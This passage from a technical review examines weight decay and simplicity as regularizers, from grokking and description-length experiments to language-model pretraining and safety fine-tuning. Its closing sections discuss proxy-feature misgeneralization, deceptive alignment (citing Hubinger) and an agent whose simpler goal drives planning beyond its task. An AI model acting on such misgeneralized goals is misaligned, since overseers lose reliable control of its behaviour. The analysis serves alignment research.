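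With a single layer, the penalties would be g² and 4m², and the split with the smallest total penalty would be g = 8 and m = 2. Varma and colleagues likewise found that weight decay can either eliminate the less efficient circuit or weaken it, depending on how the output grows with the weights.

This account explains why test accuracy can jump while both circuits change smoothly. On a new example, the memorizing circuit supports a wrong answer, and in the simplified model that Varma and colleagues simulated, the network is right as soon as g exceeds m. The delay arises because the network learns the general circuit more slowly. When they made it learn both circuits at the same speed, the delay disappeared, and when they made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell.

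The amount of data matters because a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already handles it. Below some critical number of examples, memorizing requires smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that nobody had reported before. When they continued training a network that had generalized, but on a much smaller set of examples, its test accuracy collapsed. When they trained a network on close to the critical number of examples, it generalized late and only partially, reaching a test accuracy of 83 per cent.

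Their theory also implies that the critical number does not depend on the strength of the decay, as long as it is above zero, because λ scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. A stronger penalty would therefore not make the network favor the general rule when examples are too few. The argument also does not apply to a choice between two general rules. A rule based on a proxy feature handles new training examples without needing larger weights, so more data of the same kind would not make it less efficient.

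### Other models, and training without decay

Grokking also occurs in much simpler models. Miller and colleagues produced it in a linear regression with two training examples and four inputs, three of them spurious. They started with weights of 0.9 on the spurious inputs and almost zero on the useful one. The model fitted its examples early, but its accuracy on new ones caught up only after a thousand or more passes through the data. They did not see this delay without weight decay. They called the circumstances very specific, but the case shows a penalty correcting bad starting weights that the training examples alone had left in place. In small neural networks, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs added.

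Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. When they plotted loss against the weight norm, the training loss was typically L-shaped and the test loss U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training examples at a weight norm far above the one that minimizes test loss, and weight decay then reduces the norm only slowly. They used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

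Hwang and Park (2026) challenge the importance of decay more directly in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained a two-layer network on 80 per cent of a modular addition table without weight decay, and it reliably reached perfect test accuracy. They conclude that generalization comes from learning the symmetries of addition, such as a + b = b + a, and does not require decay. In their view, decay mainly makes the network's internal representations more orderly.

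The experiment refutes the claim that an explicit penalty is necessary. It is weaker evidence that a penalty makes no difference, because the training set contained 80 per cent of the table, which is a large share. If the split is random, about four in five of the missing sums have their mirror image (b + a for a + b) in the training set. Hwang and Park's main experiments on modular arithmetic used 30 per cent of the table and included weight decay. Power and colleagues found weight decay most useful when data was scarce.

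Even when 80 per cent of the examples are used for training, decay can matter in a small network. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) used only 17 numbers and represented each as a point in a plane. He treated a + b and b + a as one example, so the network could not be tested on a sum it had already seen in reverse order. Across 100 runs at each of four decay settings between 0 and 1, test accuracy averaged 18 per cent at the lowest setting and about 50 per cent at the two highest. Guessing would have scored 6 per cent. He stopped after 2,000 passes through the data, so the runs with little decay might have improved later. He suggests that decay stops the later layers from fitting too tightly to the current positions of the points, which leaves the points free to move into regular patterns. If so, decay helps by changing the course of training as well as by favouring some finished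 solutions over others.

Hwang and Park penalized the network for violating the symmetries of the intended rule, for example by giving different answers to a + b and b + a. Without weight decay, this penalty made the network generalize up to a hundred times sooner. A designer can use such a penalty only if they know those symmetries.

### Perfect networks for six small languages

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) starts with networks that already compute the intended rule, whereas the networks in the arithmetic experiments had to find theirs. If an objective favors the intended rule, further training should keep the network or replace it with one at least as good.

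They used six artificial languages:

- aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the same with an equal number of c's added
- Dyck-1, correctly matched parentheses
- Dyck-2, correctly matched parentheses and square brackets
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1))
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. A perfect network gives the true probabilities. In aⁿbⁿ, for example, each a has a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another a, and after the first b the rest of the string is certain.

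Abudy and colleagues compared an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, no penalty and a description-length objective, which is the total number of bits needed to encode the network and the training strings. Gradient descent cannot minimize the number of bits for a network because it does not change smoothly with the weights, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a large population of networks and keeps those that score better. In the first experiment, the algorithm could add and remove units and connections as well as change weights. The table gives the percentage by which the selected network's number of bits on the test strings exceeded the smallest possible number.

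| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(A gap can be slightly negative because the test set is finite.) The description-length objective came closest to the optimum on every language. The weight penalties usually beat no penalty, but both did worse than no penalty on Dyck-2, and L2 also did worse on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the penalties because the runs without one were partly regularized too. Abudy and colleagues capped the description length in those runs at about three times that of the perfect network to keep the networks from growing without limit.

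The failures were a form of overfitting. In an arithmetic table every answer is certain, so no rule can fit the examples better than the true one. But the strings here are random samples, so a network can encode them in fewer bits than the true rule does by fitting chance patterns in them. On Dyck-1, the perfect network encoded the training strings in 1,544 bits, and the network selected under L2 encoded them in 1,479. But describing the L2 network itself took 1,140 bits, ten times as many as describing the perfect one.

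Small gaps in the table are weaker evidence that a network learned the correct rule than they appear, because the test weights each string by its true probability. For aⁿbⁿ, all strings with n above 20 have a combined probability of 0.08 per cent, so a network could fail on all of them and its score would barely change. The network selected under L1 had a gap of only 0.2 per cent, but at least once in the test set it gave the correct next symbol a probability of zero. Its score would have been infinite if Abudy and colleagues had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.

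### Changing only the weights

L1 and L2 penalties usually apply to networks whose design is already fixed, so in a second experiment Abudy and colleagues let the genetic algorithm change only the weights. Every gap on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ was then at most 0.2 per cent, with or without a penalty. On Dyck-1, the gaps were 1.1 per cent under L1, 1.2 under L2 and 1.3 without a penalty. The gaps on these tasks were small mainly because of the architecture.

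The penalties still differed on harder languages. On Dyck-2, the gap was 2.8 per cent with L1, 11.2 per cent with L2 and 19.5 per cent without a penalty, while the description-length objective kept a perfect network. On toy English, the gap was 12.7 per cent with L1, 39.3 per cent with L2 and 38.4 per cent without a penalty, so L2 did not help. The description-length objective again did best, with a gap of 0.8 per cent.

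A third experiment used gradient descent, which was possible for three of the languages but not with the description-length objective. Both L1 and L2 penalties did worse than no penalty on all three languages. On Dyck-1, the gap started at 0.8 per cent and ended at 1.0 without a penalty, 5.0 with L1 and 4.4 with L2.

Abudy and colleagues take this as evidence that the weight penalties are the wrong objective, but the penalties may instead have been too strong. On Dyck-1, the L2 penalty raised the training loss by 19 bits, a symptom of too much shrinking rather than memorization, and reduced the sum of squared weights by only 3.7. With λ = 1, those changes lower the objective only if the training loss is an average over examples rather than a total, and λ = 1 would then be a very strong penalty. They did not report results for weaker penalties.

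### Would a different λ have helped?

For the genetic search, the published norms allow a partial answer. Compare three networks for aⁿbⁿ:

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Bits for training strings | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect starting network | 15.00 | 1,531.8 | 0.0% |
| L2, changing only weights | 4.38 | 1,529.0 | 0.1% |
| L2, changing the architecture too | 2.92 | 1,514.7 | 11.4% |

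The last network has both the smallest weights and the lowest training loss, so the L2 objective ranks it first for every value of λ. The middle row addresses the previous section's objection that the perfect starting network may have larger weights than its function needs. The network in that row reproduces the function almost exactly with less than a third of the norm, but the flawed last network still ranks above it.

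In four of the six languages, the network selected under L2 beat the perfect starting network on both terms of the objective. On Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 its weights were larger, so a stronger penalty would have reversed the ranking, at a λ of about 7 for Dyck-1 and 134 for Dyck-2. The search might then have found another flawed network with smaller weights.

### Counting with small weights

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found a conflict between small weights and the right rule. They hand-built an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Their LSTM recognizes aⁿbⁿ for any n by adding 1 to its memory for each a and subtracting 1 for each b.

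At every step, an LSTM multiplies its memory by a factor between 0 and 1, which must be as close to 1 as possible for the network to keep an accurate count. The factor for an input of z is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 5, the factor is 0.993, and the network loses about half of any stored count over 100 symbols. Lan and colleagues set the relevant weights to 127, which makes the loss negligible. An LSTM therefore needs large weights to count correctly over long strings, while small weights are enough for a counter that gradually loses its count.

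They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 different configurations. The best network had seen no string with n above 21 in training but was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Unlike most of the tests above, this one distinguishes the intended rule from an approximation that works throughout training.

With λ = 1, the lowest L2 objective found near the hand-built network was about 372,000, compared with 420 near the best trained network. The hand-built network's weights of 127 are larger than necessary, since 20 would be enough for strings of many thousands of symbols. But even if every weight were scaled down in that proportion, its objective would still be about 20 times as large as the trained network's. The two networks had almost the same training loss without a penalty, so even a small λ would favor the trained network's leaky counter.

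The best configuration had no weight penalty, but this is weak evidence against mild penalties. The smallest nonzero λ tested was 0.1, and near the best trained network, an L2 penalty of that strength was more than 100 times as large as the training loss.

### Smuggling information in small weights

Under the description-length objective, the hand-built network did better than the trained one, because 127 is a large number but takes few bits to write down. Both research groups write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, takes 57 bits, even though its square is more than 300 times smaller than the square of 2/5.

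A weight penalty thus leaves a loophole, which both groups call smuggling: a small number can hold a great deal of information in its digits. Lan and colleagues illustrate it with a known way of packing a list of zeros and ones into one number. The first item contributes 1/4 if it is 0 and 3/4 if it is 1, the second contributes 1/16 or 3/16, and so on. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

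To unpack the number, a network first checks whether it is above one-half. It is, so the first item is 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 leaves 0.4375, which is below one-half, so the second item is 0. Multiplying that by 4 and subtracting 1 leaves 0.75, which is above one-half, so the last item is 1. A list of any length gives a number below 1, so in principle one weight could store every training example and still have a lower penalty than a weight of exactly 1.

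Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the original constructions stored such numbers in a network's temporary signals, not its weights, and that gradient descent would probably never find weights this contrived. In a milder and more plausible form, many weights each carry a few extra digits tuned to accidents of the sample. The best evidence for this comes from the experiments that changed only the weights, because extra units or connections cannot explain differences in description length there. On Dyck-2, the L2 penalty reduced the sum of squared weights from 35 to 29, but the network's description grew from 579 bits to 1,426 and its test gap grew to 11.2 per cent. On aⁿbⁿ, the description also grew, from 139 bits to 268, but the test gap barely changed, so extra digits are not always harmful.

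### Limits of the description-length results

The description-length objective had some advantages in these experiments. The perfect network for Dyck-1 came from an earlier search under that objective, and the perfect networks for three other languages came from earlier work on it. Abudy and colleagues built the other two by hand. Those two are more informative, because the search shortened their descriptions from 967 to 431 bits and from 870 to 414 bits, with test gaps of −0.4 and 2.0 per cent.

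The ranking of networks also depends on the choice to write weights as fractions. All the tasks are tiny, each experiment used a single random seed, and a few runs hit a 48-hour time limit. Above all, nobody can yet minimize this objective by gradient descent, the method used to train large networks. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for smooth approximations to the objective.

The objective did not always select the intended rule either. On Dyck-2, it replaced a perfect network that took 579 bits to describe with an imperfect one that took 327. The imperfect network needed 9 more bits to encode the training strings, but its description was 252 bits shorter. With about 500 training strings, there was too little data for the perfect network's better fit to outweigh its longer description.

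### How this fits with the theorems

The exact results in the previous section rest on assumptions that rule out smuggling. Musat's theorem about looped transformers assumes weights of fixed precision, and the theorem about logical formulas allows only the weights −1, 0 and 1. In Abudy and colleagues' networks a weight could be any fraction, so a smaller weight was not necessarily simpler. Ordinary computer arithmetic has a smallest step, but a weight that small incurs practically no penalty.

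Musat's theorem also applies only to very long programs and to the best possible network. But the perfect network for aⁿbⁿ takes only 139 bits to describe, and a genetic algorithm or gradient descent may stop well before reaching the best network. Abudy and colleagues suggest that gradient descent sometimes generalizes well because it does not fully minimize a flawed objective.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only a nearly shortest total description of the data, which may not come from the intended function. For Dyck-2, the shortest perfect network that Abudy and colleagues found had a total description of 2,612 bits, including the training strings. The imperfect network, which implements the wrong rule, had a total of 2,457 bits, only 6 per cent less.

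## Weight decay in the training of language models

The networks in the previous section were tiny and trained on the same few examples many times. A language model has billions of weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from a vast amount of text, most of which it trains on only once. Developers still use weight decay, and Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe a strength of λ = 0.1 as a kind of default. But the optimizer and the design of the network change what the decay does, and in some cases it no longer favors any function over another.

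In the formulas below, the L2 penalty is ½λ‖w‖², so it shrinks each weight by the fraction ηλ in each step of plain gradient descent.

### Two ways to shrink weights under Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope of the loss and a running average v of the squared slope, then moves the weight by ηm/√v. Weights with steep slopes therefore move about as fast as weights with shallow ones.

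With an L2 penalty in the loss, Adam includes the penalty's slope λw in the same averages and divides it by √v too. If two weights both equal 1 and have typical slopes of 10 and 0.1, then at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 the penalty removes about a millionth of the first weight per step and a ten-thousandth of the second. The first weight, which matters more to the loss, shrinks a hundred times more slowly.

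Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that common software libraries did exactly this and called it weight decay. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the shrinking out of the division:

w ← w − η(m/(√v + ε) + λw),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight in the example now loses a hundred-thousandth of its size per step.

Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 penalty strength reproduces this behaviour under an adaptive optimizer. To see what AdamW does minimize, suppose that √v is a fixed number s for each weight, and ignore the averaging of slopes. The update becomes

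w ← w − (η/s)(∂L/∂w + λsw),

and λsw is the slope of ½λsw². AdamW then behaves like gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty that charges more for weights with steep slopes. In real training s changes at every step, so there is no fixed penalty at all. An L2 penalty under Adam still has the same minimum as under plain gradient descent, and only the route to it changes. AdamW is thus further from the classical objective, and from the single Gaussian prior behind it.

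Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW reduced test error by about 15 per cent relative to Adam with an L2 penalty on two datasets of small images. It also made the best λ much less dependent on the learning rate, which simplifies tuning. They also found that weaker decay worked better for longer training, a pattern that has since appeared in language models too.

### When the length of the weights does not matter

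A normalization layer cancels any change in the scale of the weights before it, so only the direction of a neuron's weight vector affects the output. Those weights can therefore shrink almost to zero without changing the function the network computes, which means an L2 penalty on them cannot favor a simple function over a complicated one. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, credit Twan van Laarhoven with showing in 2017 that the usual explanation of weight decay as a regularizer does not hold for such networks.

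Decay still affects how fast they learn. Lengthening w leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope of the loss is at right angles to w. The slope is also smaller when w is longer, because a given change then turns w through a smaller angle. If the slope has size G when w has length 1, it has size G/r at length r. A gradient step therefore has length ηG/r, and it turns w by about

(ηG/r)/r = ηG/r² radians.

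The effective step size is η/r², so short weight vectors turn quickly and long ones slowly.

Each gradient step lengthens w, because it is at right angles to it, while decay shortens it. By Pythagoras, the squared length after one step is

(1 − ηλ)²r² + η²G²/r².

As ηλ is tiny, the decay removes about 2ηλr² and the gradient adds η²G²/r². These cancel at r² = G√(η/2λ). Substituting that into the angle ηG/r² gives a rotation per step of

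√(2ηλ).

The rotation does not depend on the size of the slope. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights of every such neuron turn by 0.01 radian per step, or a little over half a degree. Doubling λ has the same effect on the rotation as doubling the learning rate.

Kosson and colleagues did a similar calculation for other optimizers, treating the gradients as mostly noise, and their results predicted the behaviour of real networks well. Under AdamW, the typical size of a weight settles near √(η/2λ), which is about 0.045 for a learning rate η of 0.0004 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, both realistic for a language model. This value depends only on the training settings, so to the extent that a network follows the formula, the norm of its weights doesn't indicate how complex its learned function is.

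The calculation also helps explain why AdamW outperforms Adam with an L2 penalty. Under AdamW, all neurons settle at the same rate of rotation. With the L2 penalty, the rate depends on the size of each neuron's gradients, so some neurons learn faster than others. Kosson and colleagues achieved the benefits of weight decay with optimizers that control the rotation directly.

Developers usually lower the learning rate η during training. If λ stays fixed, the size at which the weights would settle, √(η/2λ), falls as well. Lowering λ in proportion to η keeps that size constant. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that AdamC, an optimizer with this change, had steadier weight and gradient norms than AdamW, and that the same correction improved the performance of models trained with another optimizer.

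Some weights in a language model have no normalization layer directly after them, so these results do not rule out a simplicity preference in those weights. But the results show that weight decay may help by improving the step size, so a benefit from weight decay is not evidence of a simplicity preference.

### What decay does in a single pass

A classical regularizer slightly raises the training loss but narrows the gap between training and test loss. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether weight decay does this in a language model. They trained a small GPT-2 (124 million weights) on web text at λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

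Even without decay, the generalization gap was close to zero. In nearly one-pass training, almost every example is new to the model, so memorizing old ones does little to lower the loss. Decay also reduced the final training loss, whereas a regularizer would raise it. The models with decay had a higher loss than the others for much of the run and a lower one only towards the end.

D'Angelo and colleagues suspected that the effective step size was responsible. AdamW's steps have a roughly constant length, so they turn a short weight vector further than a long one, and the effective step size is the learning rate divided by the vector's length, η/r. To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate throughout so that η/r matched a run with decay. The training losses of the two runs followed the same curve. Larger effective steps help the model move away from its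 random starting weights but add noise, most of which the falling learning rate removes before the end of training.

The match held only when the computer stored numbers in a 32-bit format. Large models usually train in a shorter format called bfloat16, which keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. The run without decay broke down midway in bfloat16. In another experiment, with longer passages of text and a higher learning rate, all three runs without decay broke down late in training, while the runs with decay stayed stable. Developers therefore have a reason to keep weight decay that is unrelated to generalization.

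This is strong evidence about why decay lowers the training loss, at least at this small scale. It is less informative about distribution shift, because D'Angelo and colleagues compared only losses on web text.

They also trained image classifiers, which are trained on each picture many times. Weight decay did reduce the classifiers' test error, but a small norm could not have been the whole reason. Three networks trained with the same λ ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, so the penalized objective had the same value for all three. Yet the networks that had started with a large learning rate had lower test error.

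D'Angelo and colleagues think that decay helps by limiting how confident the classifier can become. The training loss then levels off above zero, so the random choice of examples at each step keeps perturbing the weights. They conjecture that these perturbations steer training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights, and their measurements generally support this. This low sensitivity resembles the property that best predicted generalization in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. One could call it a kind of simplicity, but a large learning rate contributes to it as much as decay does.

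Chen et al. (2026), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, offer further evidence that weight decay can help without changing the objective. Their method shrinks a weight only when the optimizer's step on the loss already moves it towards zero. It searches for solutions of the unpenalized loss, yet it improved the final loss of language models with up to billions of weights.

### When the text repeats

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they replace "never" with "seldom". Experiments with repeated text support the weaker claim.

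Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained models with a billion weights on either 96 billion tokens of unrepeated text or one billion tokens repeated 96 times. Ordinary language models, which predict each token from those before it, gained nothing from weight decay on the unrepeated text and learned faster without it. On the repeated text, removing weight decay made their loss on new text and their benchmark scores much worse.

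The amount of computation was the same, so the difference came from repetition. A model trained on the same passage 96 times can lower its training loss by memorizing it, and weight decay limits this memorization. Training on repeated data is much closer to the situation in which Krogh and Hertz first justified weight decay, where there are too few examples to determine all the weights.

Ni and colleagues ran the same comparison on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words. These models performed well after 96 repetitions of the data even without weight decay, though slightly better with it. Because the masks change on each pass, the model rarely trains on the same problem twice. Changing the training task can therefore do much of what a weight penalty does.

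In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text eventually overfit, and that the best weight decay in this setting was about 30 times the usual strength. If computing power continues to grow faster than the supply of text, developers may have reason to use much stronger decay than they do now.

On unrepeated text, weight decay lowered the loss for D'Angelo and colleagues but not for Ni and colleagues. The length of training may explain the difference, since D'Angelo and colleagues used about 26 tokens per weight and Ni and colleagues used 96. Han and colleagues tried both short and long runs, and strong decay lowered the loss only in the short ones.

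### Stronger decay and later fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Further training, called fine-tuning, adapts it to particular tasks or teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Han and colleagues asked how weight decay during pretraining affects a model's plasticity, their term for its ability to learn from further training.

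Han and colleagues pretrained models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with up to 4 billion weights, in a single pass over the text. Most runs used 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most compute-efficient ratio, and one group of runs used 140. Within each group, only the strength of weight decay varied. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The last two columns of the table show which tested values of λ worked best.

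| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was always above the default of 0.1 and never below the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Han and colleagues tested only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 on the 4-billion-parameter model, so its optimum is uncertain. The optimum is clearer for the two smaller Llama models, because the tests on them went up to 10 and the strongest decay made them much worse.

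In the longest runs, the pretraining loss rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The base model with the lowest loss was therefore the worst choice for these tasks. Before fine-tuning, however, the model with λ = 1.0 averaged 56 per cent on five tests of language and common sense, compared with 61 per cent at the default.

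Stronger decay in pretraining still led to better results when Han and colleagues varied other settings in two sets of experiments. In one, they pretrained nine OLMo-2 models with different combinations of decay and learning rate. In the other, they fine-tuned 216 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and decay strengths.

The best λ probably falls with longer training because decay also determines how long past steps influence the weights. Each new step shrinks the contribution of all earlier ones by the fraction ηλ, so a contribution falls to about 37 per cent of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps. At the peak learning rate of the OLMo-2 runs, 0.0004, this takes 25,000 steps with the default λ of 0.1. The short run had only about 14,300 steps, so with the default much of the contribution of the earliest steps remained in the final weights. The long run had about 100,000 steps,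 enough for even the default to remove most of it.

Han and colleagues examined the models' internal signals to learn why decay improves plasticity. They found that linear classifiers could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from these signals when the models were trained with stronger decay. These models also overfitted less, with a smaller gap between their loss on the pretraining text and on new text.

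Another of their measurements bears directly on simplicity. A transformer uses two tables of weights, the query and key matrices, to select which earlier tokens to draw on. The two matrices act through their product. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and its rank is the number of directions with a non-zero factor. An L2 penalty on two matrices amounts to an L1 penalty on the stretching factors of their product, just as a penalty on u² + v² became a lasso penalty on uv. It should therefore drive some of the factors to zero and lower the rank.

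To measure this, Han and colleagues counted how many of the largest factors it takes to reach 95 per cent of their sum. At λ = 1.0, weight decay roughly halved this number for the product of the query and key matrices, but at the default of 0.1, nearly all the directions remained in use. A second product, which determines what information moves between tokens, kept almost its full rank even at 1.0. So weight decay can make part of a language model simpler by this measure, but the effect is slight at the usual strength.

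### The safety fine-tuning test

Han and colleagues also tested whether stronger decay in pretraining makes it easier to teach a model to respond safely, using a set-up from Bianchi and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned each base model on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety-related ones (1.5 to 9 per cent of the total). They then gave each fine-tuned model 100 harmful prompts, and another model scored each response from 0 (least harmful) to 4 (most harmful).

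They report that the advantage of decay above 0.1 extended to this task. They chart the scores for each model but do not give the size of the improvement as a number. Even so, this is one of the few experiments to connect a weight penalty with the safety of a language model's behaviour.

The test measured adaptability, meaning how well the model had learned from the examples of safe behaviour in its fine-tuning data. It did not check whether the model would keep to that behaviour under distribution shift, for example when working as an agent over many steps or when a harmful request looked unlike anything in its safety training. The 100 prompts also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

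Plasticity could be a disadvantage for safety. A model that learns restraint readily from a few hundred examples might lose it just as readily in later fine-tuning. Han and colleagues did not test this, but they found that models with higher plasticity sometimes retained less of their earlier abilities after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. To test it, researchers could fine-tune the same models a second time, on harmless data with no safety examples, and repeat the 100 prompts.

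At ordinary settings, weight decay does very little during safety fine-tuning. With 22,000 examples, three passes and 64 examples per step, fine-tuning takes about 1,030 steps. At the learning rate that Han and colleagues used for their smaller models, 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by no more than 0.1 per cent over the whole run. A developer who wanted a real simplicity preference at this stage would need a far stronger penalty, and if that penalty pulled the weights towards zero, it would also damage what the model had learned in pretraining.

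It is unknown how much of this applies to today's leading models. Han and colleagues list the effect on much larger models as an open question in their summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026). In the paper, they caution that for very large models trained for a long time, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than extra plasticity.

### Forcing weights to be exactly zero

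The methods above all derive from the L2 penalty. Developers rarely apply an L1 penalty to the weights of language models, although it seems a more natural way to get a simple network, since in regression it removes predictors entirely.

Ordinary gradient steps on an L1 penalty do not produce exact zeros. With a step of 0.005 towards zero, a useless weight of 0.003 moves to −0.002, then back to 0.003, and so on. An additional rule can stop the weight at zero, but scattered zeros save little time on hardware designed to multiply full tables of numbers. The penalty also shrinks the large weights that the model needs. Where a normalization layer cancels the effect of the weights' overall scale, training can reduce the penalty by scaling them all down without setting any to zero.

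In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided these problems by limiting the number of non-zero weights directly. They trained small language models with AdamW, and after each step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. This method is closer to subset selection than to the lasso, because the limit does not penalize the size of the remaining weights.

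Gao and colleagues aimed to make the models readable. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and it is hard to tell which connections matter for a given behaviour. They chose simple tasks in computer code, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the corresponding part of an ordinary model with a similar pretraining loss.

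In the quotation task, the researchers could follow the computation from start to finish. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can check this rule against the intended one, but could not have told from a low weight norm which rule the network had learned.

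For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The models whose goals and honesty are of most concern are far larger than that.

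## Arguments for and against simplicity as a guide to intended behaviour

Even if training reliably found the simplest rule that fits the data, that rule might not be the one the designers intended. Much of this difficulty already appears in a model with two weights.

### A proxy that is cheaper to use

A designer wants a model to output 2x₁. A second input, x₂, is a proxy feature that equals 3x₁ in every training example. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it fits the training data perfectly whenever

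w₁ + 3w₂ = 2.

The intended rule has weights (2, 0). Among the pairs that satisfy the equation, (0.2, 0.6) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.4 compared with 4 for the intended rule. The pair (0, 2/3) has the smallest sum of absolute values. Both penalties favour the proxy because its values are three times as large, so a smaller weight produces the same output.

If the proxy's sign flips when the model is used, x₂ becomes −3x₁. At x₁ = 1 the right answer is still 2, but the L2 model gives 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6 and the L1 model gives −2.

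Putting the inputs on a common scale helps only a little. As with the two thermometers, L2 then selects (1, 1), which gives 0 after the flip, and L1 has no unique minimum. If the proxy had been the smaller feature, with x₂ = x₁/3, L2 would have selected (1.8, 0.6) and L1 would have selected the intended (2, 0). The result depends on the relative size of the features, which is unrelated to what the designer wanted.

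No value of λ repairs this. Under the L2 penalty w₂ is three times w₁ at every strength, and a larger λ only shrinks both. What does separate the two rules is an example in which the features disagree. Suppose x₁ is always 1 or −1, and the proxy's sign is flipped in one training example out of a hundred. Minimizing the average squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights then gives:

| λ | Weights | Output at x₁ = 1, usual proxy | Output at x₁ = 1, flipped proxy |
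|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | (1.95, 0.02) | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | (1.61, 0.13) | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | (0.67, 0.43) | 1.96 | −0.62 |

Without a penalty, the single contrasting example settles the matter. With λ = 0.1 the model mostly ignores it, since getting one example in a hundred wrong adds little to the average loss. (With noisy data, some penalty might still be worth its cost.)

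The same choice between features arises in larger networks, where it is harder to say in advance which one is simpler. Hubinger (2022), in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. He reports that such models always go by colour when the colours are swapped. Brown and Young's maze agents, however, tended to go by shape.

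### What simplicity pressure can remove

A preference for simplicity looks most useful when the alternative to the intended rule is a long list of special cases. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine training a model on one long, complicated maze. The model could store every turn or contain a general method for finding a path. Because only the list of turns gets longer with the maze, a strong enough preference for short descriptions would favor the general method, even though the training data never required it. Varma and colleagues' account of grokking has the same structure, with weight norm in place of description length.

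A preference for simplicity can also extend good behaviour to new situations by dropping conditions from a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", and they list regularization among the possible sources of a bias towards simpler goals. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model to follow instructions in English, and the model also followed them in French. But some conditions are needed. If an agent should collect coins only until a training episode ends, valuing coins at any time is a simpler goal, but it gives the agent reasons to plan far beyond the task.

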